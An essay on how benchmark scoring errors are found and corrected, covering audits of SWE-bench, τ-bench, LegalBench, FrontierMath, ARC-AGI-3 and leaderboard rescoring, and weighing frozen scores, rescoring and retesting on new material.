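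People are much more likely to check failures than passes, particularly if they built the model, whereas a competitor would probably start with the passes. Somebody will complain about a correct answer marked wrong because it looks unfair, but the opposite error does not bother anyone on the team.

This argument applies only to the usual sort of correction. If the reviewer checked passes and failures equally carefully, preferably without knowing which were which, the problem would mostly go away. But that requires reading 200 answers instead of 60, and few teams will do it on a large benchmark.

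### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems taken from issue reports in open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the existing code and writes a change, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

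By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

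Most of the faults would lead a scorer to reject good work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so many valid solutions fail with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

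The 59.4% applies only to the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, but that is the overall rate only if the other 362 problems, which this audit did not examine, are all sound. In the 200-task example, 10% of the failures (six of 60) were scoring errors, while the scorer's error rate over all 200 tasks was 5.5%.

The way OpenAI chose the 138 problems also affects which faults it could find. Unfair tests make models fail, so a problem with unfair tests was likely to be audited. If a problem's tests are too weak, o3 may have passed them every time, in which case OpenAI never audited the problem. The audit also judged problems rather than answers. An unfair test can reject both good and bad solutions, so we can't tell from the 82 problems how many rejected answers should have passed.

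Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the opposite audit in *TestJack*, looking for faults in solutions that had passed. They ran GPT-5.6 twice on each of the 500 problems, then used language-model agents to write new tests for behaviour the description requires. A test counted against a solution only if the reference solution passed it, the model's solution failed it, and a second agent agreed that the description requires the behaviour.

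This method overturned 61 of 805 passes and lowered the score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, it overturned 219 of 751 passes and lowered the score from 51.4% to 36.4%. Yao and colleagues used the failed solutions only to calculate the overall rate, so their audit could not have raised a score, while an audit of rejected solutions could only have raised one. Neither audit gives the corrected score, and we can't simply add their results because the audits examined different models' work and counted different things.

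### Choosing among repairs

Even a reviewer who reads every answer has to judge which ones are correct. The comma bug is clear, but real outputs also include answers that are correct except for the unit, rounded when the key isn't, or followed by an explanation that contradicts them. A strict repair and a lenient repair may both be defensible.

Suppose the team with the 200-task benchmark can think of eight such repairs. Each repair changes the verdict on 16 disputed tasks, and each changed verdict is as likely to gain a point as to lose one, so the average effect of a repair on the score is zero. The net change from one repair is the sum of 16 steps of +1 or −1, which has a standard deviation of √16 = 4 tasks, or 2 percentage points.

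If the team picks a repair at random, the expected change in the score is zero. If it tries all eight and keeps the highest-scoring one, it can expect to gain about 2.8 points, because the largest of eight independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. In more than 98% of cases, at least one of the eight will raise the score. None of this gain reflects anything the model did, yet it is nearly as large as the 3 points gained by restoring six correct answers.

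The independence assumption favors the argument by overstating the expected gain. Real repairs overlap, since a lenient rule about units and a lenient rule about rounding may rescue the same answers, and having only 60 failures limits the points available to win back. If the effects of any two repairs had a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain would fall to about 2 points. With only two independent repairs to choose from, it would be about 1.1 points, and with twenty, about 3.7. A repair that most people would accept, like the comma fix, isn't a coin flip, so the calculation applies only to disputed repairs.

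The score can drift upwards even if the team never computes eight scores and picks the largest. The team could try one repair, dislike the result, notice a real problem with that repair and move on to the next, and every step would be reasonable.

Defensible corrections to the same score can differ widely. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, the models' reported success rate was 45.7%, and the full audit by Yao and colleagues reduced it to 25.8%. They also tried a reduced version of the audit, which examines a few solutions to each task closely and reruns any damaging test on all the other solutions. It overturned 1,822 passes instead of 1,240, which would put the success rate at about 16.5%. Only about half of its rejections matched those of the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. A team that wanted to publish a corrected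 score would have to choose between the two versions, knowing which gave its model the higher score.

Even removing faulty tasks requires deciding how faulty a task must be to be dropped. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated scores on five benchmarks under two rules, one dropping only tasks with major flaws and the other also dropping those with minor flaws. Even the first rule moved scores enough to matter for rankings. The paper recommends publishing the adjusted scores next to the raw ones, which a strict reader could accept as long as the raw score remains the official result.

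### Withdrawing the benchmark

OpenAI could have removed the 82 faulty problems from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated every score. A model with 80.9% on the full set that had failed all 82 would have risen to about 97% on the remaining 418. If it had passed some of them, its new score would have been lower, and there would have been the question of how it passed faulty problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

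The second problem with SWE-bench Verified was contamination. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks, so each had evidently seen part of the benchmark in training. A better scorer wouldn't fix that. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

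The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, did not last long. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. On closer review of those tasks, software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%.

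This audit was less one-sided than the first because it also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. These percentages are also shares of the whole benchmark, but they count as sound the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, which neither group reviewed in depth.

Anyone rescoring SWE-bench Pro would have had to choose between two lists of tasks flagged as broken. Removing the tasks on the agents' list would leave 531, and removing those on the engineers' list would leave 482. OpenAI published both counts, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted its recommendation, but it did not publish a corrected score.

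Withdrawal is a third option besides keeping a score and changing it. It leaves the old numbers as they were, and nobody has to choose a new rule while looking at its effect. But hindsight can still influence the decision to withdraw. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed, and a developer could in principle lose faith in a benchmark just when its competitors pull ahead. Nothing in these two audits suggests that this happened, and OpenAI published its reasons both times, but a rule for when to retire a benchmark would be more convincing if the developer had written it before seeing the scores. Withdrawal also leaves everyone without a measurement until a replacement exists, and in this case the replacement had many of the same faults.

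### Rescoring can go wrong too

A corrected score is a new measurement, made with newer and usually less tested code. Li and colleagues introduced a scoring bug while fixing another. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger example in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Its developers supply a command for regrading stored conversations whenever the grading code changes.

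Liu ran this command on public files from the benchmark's telephone-support tasks. To detect whether a conversation was recorded in a special mode, the command looks for one particular agent name. Four files had been recorded in that mode by an agent with a slightly different name. The command therefore rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, and every stored action that used those tools failed. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command issued warnings but no error, and it printed an ordinary-looking score.

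A drop of that size would alarm anyone who still had the old score. A faulty regrade that moved a score by three points in the expected direction would be much harder to notice. Even regrades that work as intended can change rankings. When Liu applied revised criteria to 800 stored airline conversations, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and two models swapped places.

The frozen score is useful even to people who intend to correct it. Liu traced the fault partly by regrading a similar file whose agent name the command did recognize, which gave exactly the recorded score. A team that overwrites its old scores can't make this comparison.

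### A number known to be wrong

The main objection to the strict view is that it leaves a false number in public. Someone who sees "70%" will believe it, and refusing to fix a measurement seems an odd way to defend it. Defenders reply that the flaw is disclosed beside the number. For the 200 tasks, the disclosure might be that the scorer wrongly rejected six of the 60 failures and that nobody has checked the 140 passes. A reader can add the six back and get 73%, but will also know that this figure is probably too high, because some of the unchecked passes may be wrong.

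Some organizations already do something like this. The research group Epoch AI still has its *SWE-bench Verified* page online, with the label "Flawed" next to the name. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents across many benchmarks, has gone further, and its experience shows where the reply is weak.

One of HAL's benchmarks asks agents to change flight bookings for a simulated customer, and the grader checks the result only when the conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation, so the grader checked only 51% of its conversations and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. A rival agent built for this benchmark had 98% checked. Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the unchecked conversations on the 41 tasks that involve the booking database. The general-purpose agent's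 success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and its 13-point deficit disappeared.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault within about five weeks but had not changed the scores as of 3 November 2026. In a note added to the page, they describe the general agent's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with the rival's. Visitors to the page now get a fair warning, but as Liu points out, people have already downloaded the data and copied the scores into other documents, and those copies don't include the note. Liu suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset, which would help people who download it but not those who see a score copied onto a slide.

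A note may also leave out what readers need to know. Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice when calculating the cost of each run. One run is listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. HAL explains the double counting in a note and warns that it does not affect all entries equally, so a reader looking at a single price can't tell whether to halve it. Because the error did not change every entry by the same factor, the ranking of the two agents was misleading as well as their costs, and readers use a leaderboard to compare agents.

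The size of the error matters as well. A note is probably enough when the frozen score is 70% and the correct score is 70.5%, but it is not much use for something like the spurious 48-point gap in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The strict rule would also let a team that built the model keep a score inflated by a lenient scorer and cite the freeze as the reason.

Whether a repair breaks a freeze depends on what the team froze. In the HAL case, Liu kept the benchmark's rule and applied it to conversations that the software had skipped. Chen and colleagues similarly consider a frozen criterion unchanged when someone repairs the surrounding code so that the criterion works as written. If the 200-task team had frozen a sentence saying that an answer is correct if it gives the same number as the key, the comma fix would carry out that rule. If the team had frozen only the scorer's code, the same fix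 would break the freeze.

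## The case for correcting and rescoring

Critics of the strict view think the 200-task team should fix the comma bug, run the repaired scorer on all 200 stored answers and make the result the official score, while keeping the old 70% on record. They can accept that knowing the results biases repairs and still argue that freezing the scoring rule only ensures that nobody chose it for its effect on this model, not that it measures what people want to learn from the score.

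Rerunning the repaired scorer on all 200 answers also avoids part of the problem with one-sided audits, because it applies the same rule to every answer and can remove points as well as add them. But the score can still influence which bugs people look for.

Some scorers are also off by far more than the few points the 200-task team could expect to gain by choosing among defensible repairs.

### Tax answers with cents

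Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks that ask a model to apply written rules to a case, for example to decide how much tax a person owes. They picked benchmarks whose data, code or scorers they could inspect, so we can't infer from the audit how common errors are in benchmarks of this kind.

One of the nine is a tax task called SARA in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The model reads the statute and the facts, and the prompt tells it to state the amount first. The scorer deletes commas and decimal points, takes the first run of digits as the answer *p*, and compares it with the reference *r*. It accepts the answer if

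|*p*/(*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1,

which is meant to allow an error of about 10%. In one case the reference was $259,487 and a model answered $259,487.13. With the decimal point gone, the scorer read 25948713, about 100 times the reference, and rejected the answer. It would have accepted $2,594.87, because that becomes 259487.

The formula also fails when the reference is zero, because *p* then has to lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and no whole number does. Four of the 96 test cases have a reference of zero, so no model could pass them.

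Xiao and Cai changed the scorer only to keep the decimal point and to accept an exact zero when the reference is zero. They then rescored stored responses from three models. Acceptance rose by 81 to 86 percentage points, almost entirely because of the decimal point, and no previously accepted answer was rejected. GPT6 Luna had led the other two models by one answer under the old scorer but came last under the new one. The new order may not be stable either, because there was one response per case and the final totals were close, at 91, 88 and 87. Xiao and Cai don't claim that it is stable.

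The old scorer had mostly measured whether a model left out the cents. Someone who wanted to keep the frozen score could publish "8 out of 96" with a note that the scorer mishandles decimals, but readers couldn't work out from that note that the corrected score was 91.

The same audit found an error in the answer key of RuleArena Tax, a benchmark based on US tax forms. On the form, filers subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the subtraction gives −1,090. The program that generated the key carried the negative number forward and calculated a refund of $387 instead of a tax bill of $703. Applying the zero rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

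All three models gained from this correction. Of the 62 verdicts that changed, 61 went from rejected to accepted, and in 48 of those the response had explicitly entered zero, as the form requires. The one answer that lost its pass contained other mistakes that happened to cancel out, so it had matched the faulty key.

A correction can also lower scores. ConditionalQA asks questions about policy documents, and its official scorer leaves a question out of the average if the prediction file contains no prediction for it, so a model can score higher by not answering than by answering wrongly. Xiao and Cai asked for answers in a fixed data format, and 24 of Luna's responses and 53 of Gemma's did not yield a usable prediction. Counting these as zero moved Gemma from a near tie with Haiku to last place.

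| Model | LegalBench SARA, accepted of 96 | RuleArena Tax, accepted of 300 | ConditionalQA, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 → 91 | 209 → 224 | 58.6% → 58.6% |
| GPT6 Luna | 9 → 87 | 241 → 261 | 52.3% → 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 → 88 | 195 → 220 | 58.0% → 47.2% |

The audit has weaknesses. Language models helped with the reviews, no tax or legal expert took part, and the reviewers saw each proposed finding before they judged it. The tax responses were also sorted with the scores visible. These weaknesses hardly matter for the decimal-point error, which a user had already reported on LegalBench's public issue tracker in September 2026 and which anyone can test by running both versions of the scorer. They matter more for the count of 48, because somebody had to read the responses and decide what they showed.

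### Stored answers and new ones

Xiao and Cai think only some repairs permit rescoring. If only the key or the scorer was wrong, and the rules, the question and the case stay the same, a team can rescore the stored responses and report both versions. If the repair changes what the model sees or what the question asks, the team needs new responses. If the material doesn't support a definite answer, the record gets no new label. The team may drop such a record, but must then report the number of cases before and after.

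An experiment with OpenExempt, a benchmark about which possessions a debtor can protect from creditors, shows why a model must answer again when its inputs change. Some tasks supply amounts from steps that the model can treat as already solved. For one car worth $8,200, the supplied amount is $4,450, the most that one exemption can protect, but the final answer key protects all $8,200 under the same exemption. The program had applied the exemption once to calculate the supplied amount and twice to calculate the final answer.

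Xiao and Cai wrote a simplified version of the task with 69 cases and stated the assumptions that the original had left open. They then collected new answers under three conditions. Haiku got 50 right with the released amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and 69 with no amounts. The wrong steps had evidently misled it, and no change to the scorer could have shown what it would have answered without them. The correction was less useful to the other models. Luna went from 66 to 68 and Gemma from 65 to 64, though both also got all 69 when they had to work out the amounts themselves.

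In RuleArena's airline task, the model calculates the price of a trip, including baggage fees. The rules don't specify which bags get the free allowances, and one passenger's total is $1,019 or $949 depending on the choice. The answer key uses the cheaper allocation. Adding "choose the cheapest allocation" to the prompt would make the key correct for new answers, but a model given the original prompt was answering a different question.

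PolicyGuardBench has conflicting labels, which neither rescoring nor new responses can fix. Each model receives a policy and a summary of what a web agent did, and must judge whether the agent broke the policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records with identical inputs and conflicting labels, 780 records in all. Either some labels are wrong or the summaries leave out something important, and the records don't show which. On the held-out test records, the answers of any model that always gives the same answer to the same input must differ from at least 61 labels.

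Xiao and Cai were similarly cautious about single cases. One ConditionalQA question asks whether an employer may make 25 people redundant without holding a consultation. The answer in the key is yes, which the official guidance plainly doesn't support. But the story mentions only that there was no *full* consultation, and a partial one might have been enough, so they recorded the fault without giving the case a new answer.

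Under the rule, the 200-task team may rescore because fixing the comma bug changes neither the questions nor the key. The team would not be allowed to rewrite an unclear question and then apply the new key to old answers.

### Replaying 4,320 conversations

The single-author preprint *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a scoring fault in its own experiment, which used τ-bench. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a shop's database. The scorer checks whether the database ends up in the right state and whether the agent told the customer certain facts.

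τ-bench's scorer determines the correct database state by resetting the database and running a reference solution on it, but it never restores the agent's version. The verdict is still correct because the scorer hashes the agent's database before the reset. The fault does not affect the benchmark's own runner, which uses that verdict and doesn't read the database again.

Chen's testing software scored each conversation again, in a separate step after the session had ended. By then the database already held the reference solution, so the software compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that did nothing except say goodbye would pass the database check. Chen accepts responsibility for scoring again and blames τ-bench only for the side effect that made it unsafe to do so.

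The experiment contained 4,320 conversations, and the faulty labels marked the database as correct in 4,194 of them. Chen couldn't reproduce the conversations, because the company serving the models offers no way to fix their randomness or keep a model version unchanged. But the software had saved every tool call, or instruction the agent sent to the database. For each conversation, Chen started with a clean database, ran the saved calls in order, and compared the final state with the reference. This needs no model and always gives the same result.

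Chen checked the replay in two ways. The first used 137 conversations that had hit a step limit. These had never gone through the faulty code, so their original labels were correct, and the replay reproduced all 137 labels. The second compared the text that the database tools had originally returned to the agents with the text returned in the replay. The two matched, character for character, in all 33,402 cases. If the replay had reconstructed the wrong database, some of these replies would almost certainly have differed.

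After the correction, 2,883 conversations had a correct database, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 conversations went from pass to fail, and none went from fail to pass, as one would expect from a fault that made the check compare the reference solution with itself.

Some agents' scores fell more than others, which changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to about 64% and from first place to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% and moved from second to first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's original lead of 0.3 points was too small to distinguish the two agents. Qwen3.7-Plus now leads it by 8.8 points, a clearer difference (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). But Qwen3.7-Plus is only 1.2 points ahead of the new runner-up, Qwen3.8-Max, and that difference could easily be chance. These results all come from 30 shop tasks and models served by one company.

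The difference between 94.3% and 65.5% matters to someone deciding whether to let an agent handle customer orders. The error also made the agents look better than they were, which is more dangerous than making them look worse.

The replay also suggests that the conjecture behind the red line in *Patching the Protocol* is too broad. The conjecture is that no check can vindicate data from a program that measured the wrong thing. Chen's software measured the wrong thing in nearly every conversation, but the two checks give good evidence that the saved tool calls were sound. The conjecture may still hold when the fault affects the raw record, or when nobody kept one.

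Chen tried the same auditing method on a second benchmark but could not test it there, because the logs did not contain enough information to reconstruct the correct final state. Chen also points out that scoring the same finished conversation twice and comparing the verdicts would have exposed the original fault with very little effort.

### Corrections on public leaderboards

The Open LLM Leaderboard compared models that anyone can download, and one of its tests, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 difficult school and university problems. Each prompt included five worked examples ending with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", and the model had to end its answer the same way. The scorer extracted the answer from this ending, converted it to a mathematical expression and compared it with the answer key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the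 scorer could not parse many intervals and matrices, did not recognize "*k* = 1" as the answer 1, and found no answer if the model ended with a different sentence.

The maintainers replaced the scorer and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. The average model was credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for models in the Qwen family and almost tripled for DeepSeek models. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed completely. On the overall leaderboard, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

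Hugging Face knew the scores when it made this change. It first noticed the problem because Qwen models scored far below their developer's reported results. This is a reasonable way to find a bug, but it only finds bugs that make a model look worse than its developer says. But the company applied the new scorer to every model, including thousands whose results nobody had complained about. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, a commentary on the episode, accepts that recalculating old scores can make them easier to compare, but says the revision should stay visible so that readers can tell whether the model or the scorer has changed.

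GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a similar fault. A Stanford AI Lab blog post reports that 88 of the questions were flawed, and that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest after a revision. Some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key, but the grader also rejected answers such as "$4.00" when the key had "4". People who inspected the first 100 questions judged about 30 invalid, about 28 of them because of grading problems. DeepSeek-R1 may have ranked low mainly because of how it wrote its numbers, although the post doesn't trace the change in rank to particular questions.

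The Stanford researchers used the 88 flaws, which human annotators had found earlier, to test a method for finding such questions automatically. A model that scores well on the whole benchmark should usually do well on any one question, so the method flags questions where strong models fail and weaker ones succeed. A language model then reviews the question, the answer key and a few responses, and human experts decide whether the question is flawed. Across nine benchmarks, the experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

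Starting from the scores is less worrying here than it was with the Qwen models, because a formula picks the questions and treats every model alike. But the formula assumes that the overall score is a fair guide to ability. On LegalBench's tax task, the decimal bug had rejected nearly every answer from every model, so the scores would probably have given the formula little useful information.

One reason to correct such errors is that people act on the scores. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the same research, says developers use benchmark results when they allocate funding and decide whether to release a model. Anyone choosing a model for arithmetic from the unrevised ranking would have passed over one of the best. Sanmi Koyejo, who led the work with Sang Truong, describes the reaction from benchmark developers as "mixed". Most agree that measurements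 should be more reliable, but many are reluctant to commit to maintaining a benchmark after they publish it.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI, which runs it, had once reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and reported errors in about 1 in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before any new scores appeared. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, which leaves 338. The old version remains available.

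Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. Even a completely impartial correction of the key would almost always raise scores. When the key contains a wrong number, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, and a model that gets it wrong is unlikely to give the same wrong number.

Epoch AI already knew the published scores when it reviewed FrontierMath, but according to its notice, it reviewed the whole benchmark and not just the problems that models had failed. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so a reader might wonder whether the revision helped OpenAI's models. When version 2 appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the first three tiers.

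Some older models also got new scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces the announcement, mentions "a selection of notable models". The changelog doesn't separate the 135 corrections into changes to the question and changes to the answer key. That breakdown would be useful because, under Xiao and Cai's rule, every model needs to answer a changed question again.

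ARC-AGI-3 was rescored for a different reason. It consists of 135 small games whose rules players have to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline on each level was the second-best human tester. In April, after people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games, the organizers changed the baseline to the median tester. They also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%.

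*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize gives two reasons for rescoring. First, on at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky tester had set a baseline that skill alone could not reach. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%, because the surplus above the cap did not count. ARC Prize estimates the effect of rescoring at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The best models were scoring below 1% at the time, so even a fraction of that was a large relative change.

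ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new rules to 14 April and lists new versions of 15 games on the same day. If those versions play differently, a change in a model's score on them could come from the games as well as the rules.

### When the task text settles the correction

One way to judge a correction is to imagine giving the task text, the key and the faulty scorer to two people who have seen no outputs or scores. If both would write the same repair, hindsight can have had little influence on it. None of these projects ran this test, but in several cases the result is easy to guess.

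The decimal point correction passes because the LegalBench prompt is for an amount, with no rule against cents, and $259,487.13 is plainly not 26 million dollars. The zero in the tax form passes because the instruction is printed on the form. Chen's correction passes because it applies τ-bench's own standard to the database as the agent actually left it. In all three cases, the rule already existed and the software had failed to apply it.

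Even here, someone has to decide how much to correct. The program behind the tax key also enters zero for a missing form in all 300 cases, and Xiao and Cai did not change that. They kept LegalBench's 10% tolerance too, although a tax bill that is 9% wrong is not much use to a taxpayer. A correction this narrow leaves them fewer choices to make, but the corrected score is free only of the faults they chose to repair.

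MATH-Hard is harder to classify. Two people would probably agree that a scorer should be able to read a matrix. They might not agree that it should accept 0.333333 when the key says 1/3, as the new scorer does, because a mathematics teacher could well insist on the exact value. They would be even less likely to agree about accepting answers without the closing sentence shown in the prompt's examples, since a model that ended differently had failed to follow those examples. Hugging Face says that rejecting such answers is a problem when measuring a model's ability in mathematics specifically. Someone testing whether a model can be trusted to return answers in a required format might have kept the old rule.

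Hugging Face stopped giving zero for answers in the wrong format. Xiao and Cai did nearly the opposite on ConditionalQA, giving zero for responses that failed to produce a prediction in the required format. Both decisions have good reasons. If missing predictions don't count, a model can raise its average by not answering, and if format counts for too much, a mathematics test becomes a test of following instructions. But the task text alone doesn't settle either case, and the choice moved Gemma's score by almost 11 points.

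ARC-AGI-3's change of baseline from the second-best human to the median one is better described as a revised definition of the score than as a correction, because nothing in the games implies that a player should be compared with either. The organizers had good arguments for the median, but they could have made most of them before the launch, and by April they knew how the models were doing.

Even experts sometimes have to use judgment when correcting an answer key. If an answer in FrontierMath's key is wrong, a mathematician can prove the right one, although it may take days. But in a benchmark built from Thai school and professional exams, the expert who worked with Stanford AI Lab found reasoning questions that depend on cultural norms and have no single correct answer, so any new key for them would be one person's view of the norm.

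Many corrections combine the fix for a plain bug with a decision about what to measure, and publishing the two steps separately makes them easier to judge. Xiao and Cai did this for the tax task, where keeping the decimal point raises Haiku's score from 8 to 87 and the rule about zero adds four more. Hugging Face could have published one set of scores with the reading errors fixed and the prescribed closing sentence still required, and another without that requirement. DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a box instead of that sentence, so readers would have seen how much of those models' gain came from the maintainers' decision to drop the requirement.

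## The case for repairing and testing again on new material

Even a careful team can miss new faults when it rescores stored answers, because it is testing the repair on the same answers that led to it. Suppose the 200-task team fixes the comma bug by deleting every comma before comparing an answer with the key. The six wrongly rejected answers now pass. But a model that writes 1.5 in the European style, as "1,5", now also passes on a task whose answer is 15. If none of the 200 stored answers contains a decimal comma, rescoring them can't reveal this fault.

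On the third view, the team may repair whatever it likes, but it may not call the repair an improvement until it has tested it on tasks, runs or models that nobody had seen when the team designed the repair. The team keeps the old 70% on record, freezes the repaired scorer before the new test, and bases its claim on the new results.

Testing the repaired pipeline on new material removes lucky gains. A team that picks whichever of eight defensible repairs scores best can gain nearly 3 points on the old answers, but if the gain was luck, it won't recur on new ones. But a repair that is too lenient will be just as lenient on the new answers, and the team can catch that only if someone knows which of those answers are right.

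A new score is also noisy. If the model's true success rate is 73%, its score on 200 new tasks will usually fall within about 6 points of that, so the team can't tell from one new score whether 70% or 73% was closer to the truth. The team would do better to run the old and repaired scorers on the same new answers and look only at the cases where they disagree. There may be about six of these, and a person who doesn't know which scorer gave which verdict can judge them in a few minutes.

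### Why the old set can't judge the repair

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, hold that a test set used to devise a repair can't provide an independent evaluation of it, and that only blind sets written afterwards can. They study software that converts a request written for one company's language model into the format of another's. Conversion can silently lose information. For example, if a tool call failed but the converted request omits the error flag, the receiving model treats the failure as an ordinary result.

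Their checker, isloss, applies 27 fixed rules to a request before and after conversion. To find out how many losses it misses, they assembled 20 batches of request pairs with planted faults, along with harmless changes that the checker should let through. They used the first eight batches while writing the rules, and the final rules catch 140 of the 177 planted faults in those batches (79.1%). Once the rules were final, language-model agents wrote six more batches from the companies' documentation, without access to the checker's code. On these, isloss caught 95 of 125 faults (76.0%) and raised false alarms on 2 of 100 harmless changes.

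The 3-point drop is well within chance variation for samples of this size, so there is little sign that the rules fitted the early batches too closely. Checking for this required new batches. Detection rates also varied widely across the new fault batches, at 82%, 86% and 63%, so a team that stopped after two would have rated its checker much more highly.

Liu and colleagues later tried repairs and had agents write four more batches to test them. They keep those comparisons in an archive, separate from the published accuracy figures, which describe the frozen checker. The frozen checker caught 65 of the 95 faults in the later batches (68%). They also voided two batches before scoring because a script had generated them, whereas the protocol called for an agent working from the documentation. The frozen checker caught 36 of the 48 faults in the voided fault batch (75%), or 40 if crashes count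 as detections, so excluding that batch didn't make the result look better.

The isloss figures don't show a repair failing on new material, but another project offers a small example. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (Apon, Hasan and Rahman, 2026) examines Navigation World Models (NWM), which predicts what a robot's camera will see as the robot moves. The evaluation code has to turn the robot's recorded movements into numbers the same way the training code did. The two differed in three ways, so the model received inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the evaluation counted the resulting errors as the model's.

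On 50 video clips, correcting all three differences reduced the prediction error from 0.236 to 0.135. Correcting just one of them, a constant that the evaluation code mistakenly added only to the first step, raised the error to 0.284.

Apon and colleagues built a tool, ActRosetta, that compares a model's training and evaluation code and identifies the differences. They tried it on eight public code repositories, and it reached a verdict on three. After studying those eight, they repaired the tool by extending the range of conventions it could represent. The number of verdicts rose to six, though two depended on the researchers' own assumptions or placeholder values. On eight more repositories, chosen before they read any of the relevant code, the repair added no verdicts, and they left it out of their reported results. Eight repositories is a very small sample, but a report on the first eight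 alone would have shown the repair doubling the tool's coverage.

A test set that has already been opened can still expose a bad repair. When the tool refused one repository because a column of its data never changed, Apon and colleagues wrote a rule to drop such columns. The rule worked on that repository, but it caused 49 crashes and one wrong answer on test sets they had already opened. They then gave up the claim, as required by a stopping rule they had set beforehand.

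### Four sealed runs

Those opened test sets came from the project's main trial of ActRosetta, a series of four sealed runs. Before each run, Apon and colleagues set their targets and froze the code by hash. A separate automated agent, with no access to the code or to earlier sets, then wrote pairs of programs and labelled the differences between them. The team stored the tool's answers before opening the labels. Exact recovery means the tool listed every true difference in a pair and no others. Some pairs were deliberately outside the tool's range, and it was supposed to refuse those.

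| Run | Exact recovery | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70/76 (92%) | 37/41 (90%) |
| 2 | 70/86 (81%) | 40/46 (87%) |
| 3 | 79/90 (88%) | 46/47 (98%) |
| 4 | 73/91 (80%) | 48/48 (100%) |

After each of the first three runs, the team traced the misses, fixed the code, froze it again and tested it on a new set. Exact recovery fell short of the 95% target every time. All four results stand as originally scored, and Apon and colleagues warn against reading them as steady progress.

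The tool missed six of the 76 pairs in the first set. If the team had kept reusing that set, it would probably have seen steady progress. Fixing three of the misses, then two more, then the last would have raised the reported rate from 92% to 96%, 99% and then 100%. Each figure would have been correct, but a fix can work on one particular pair without helping on others of its kind, and the rate on a reused set rises just as much for a narrow fix as for a general one.

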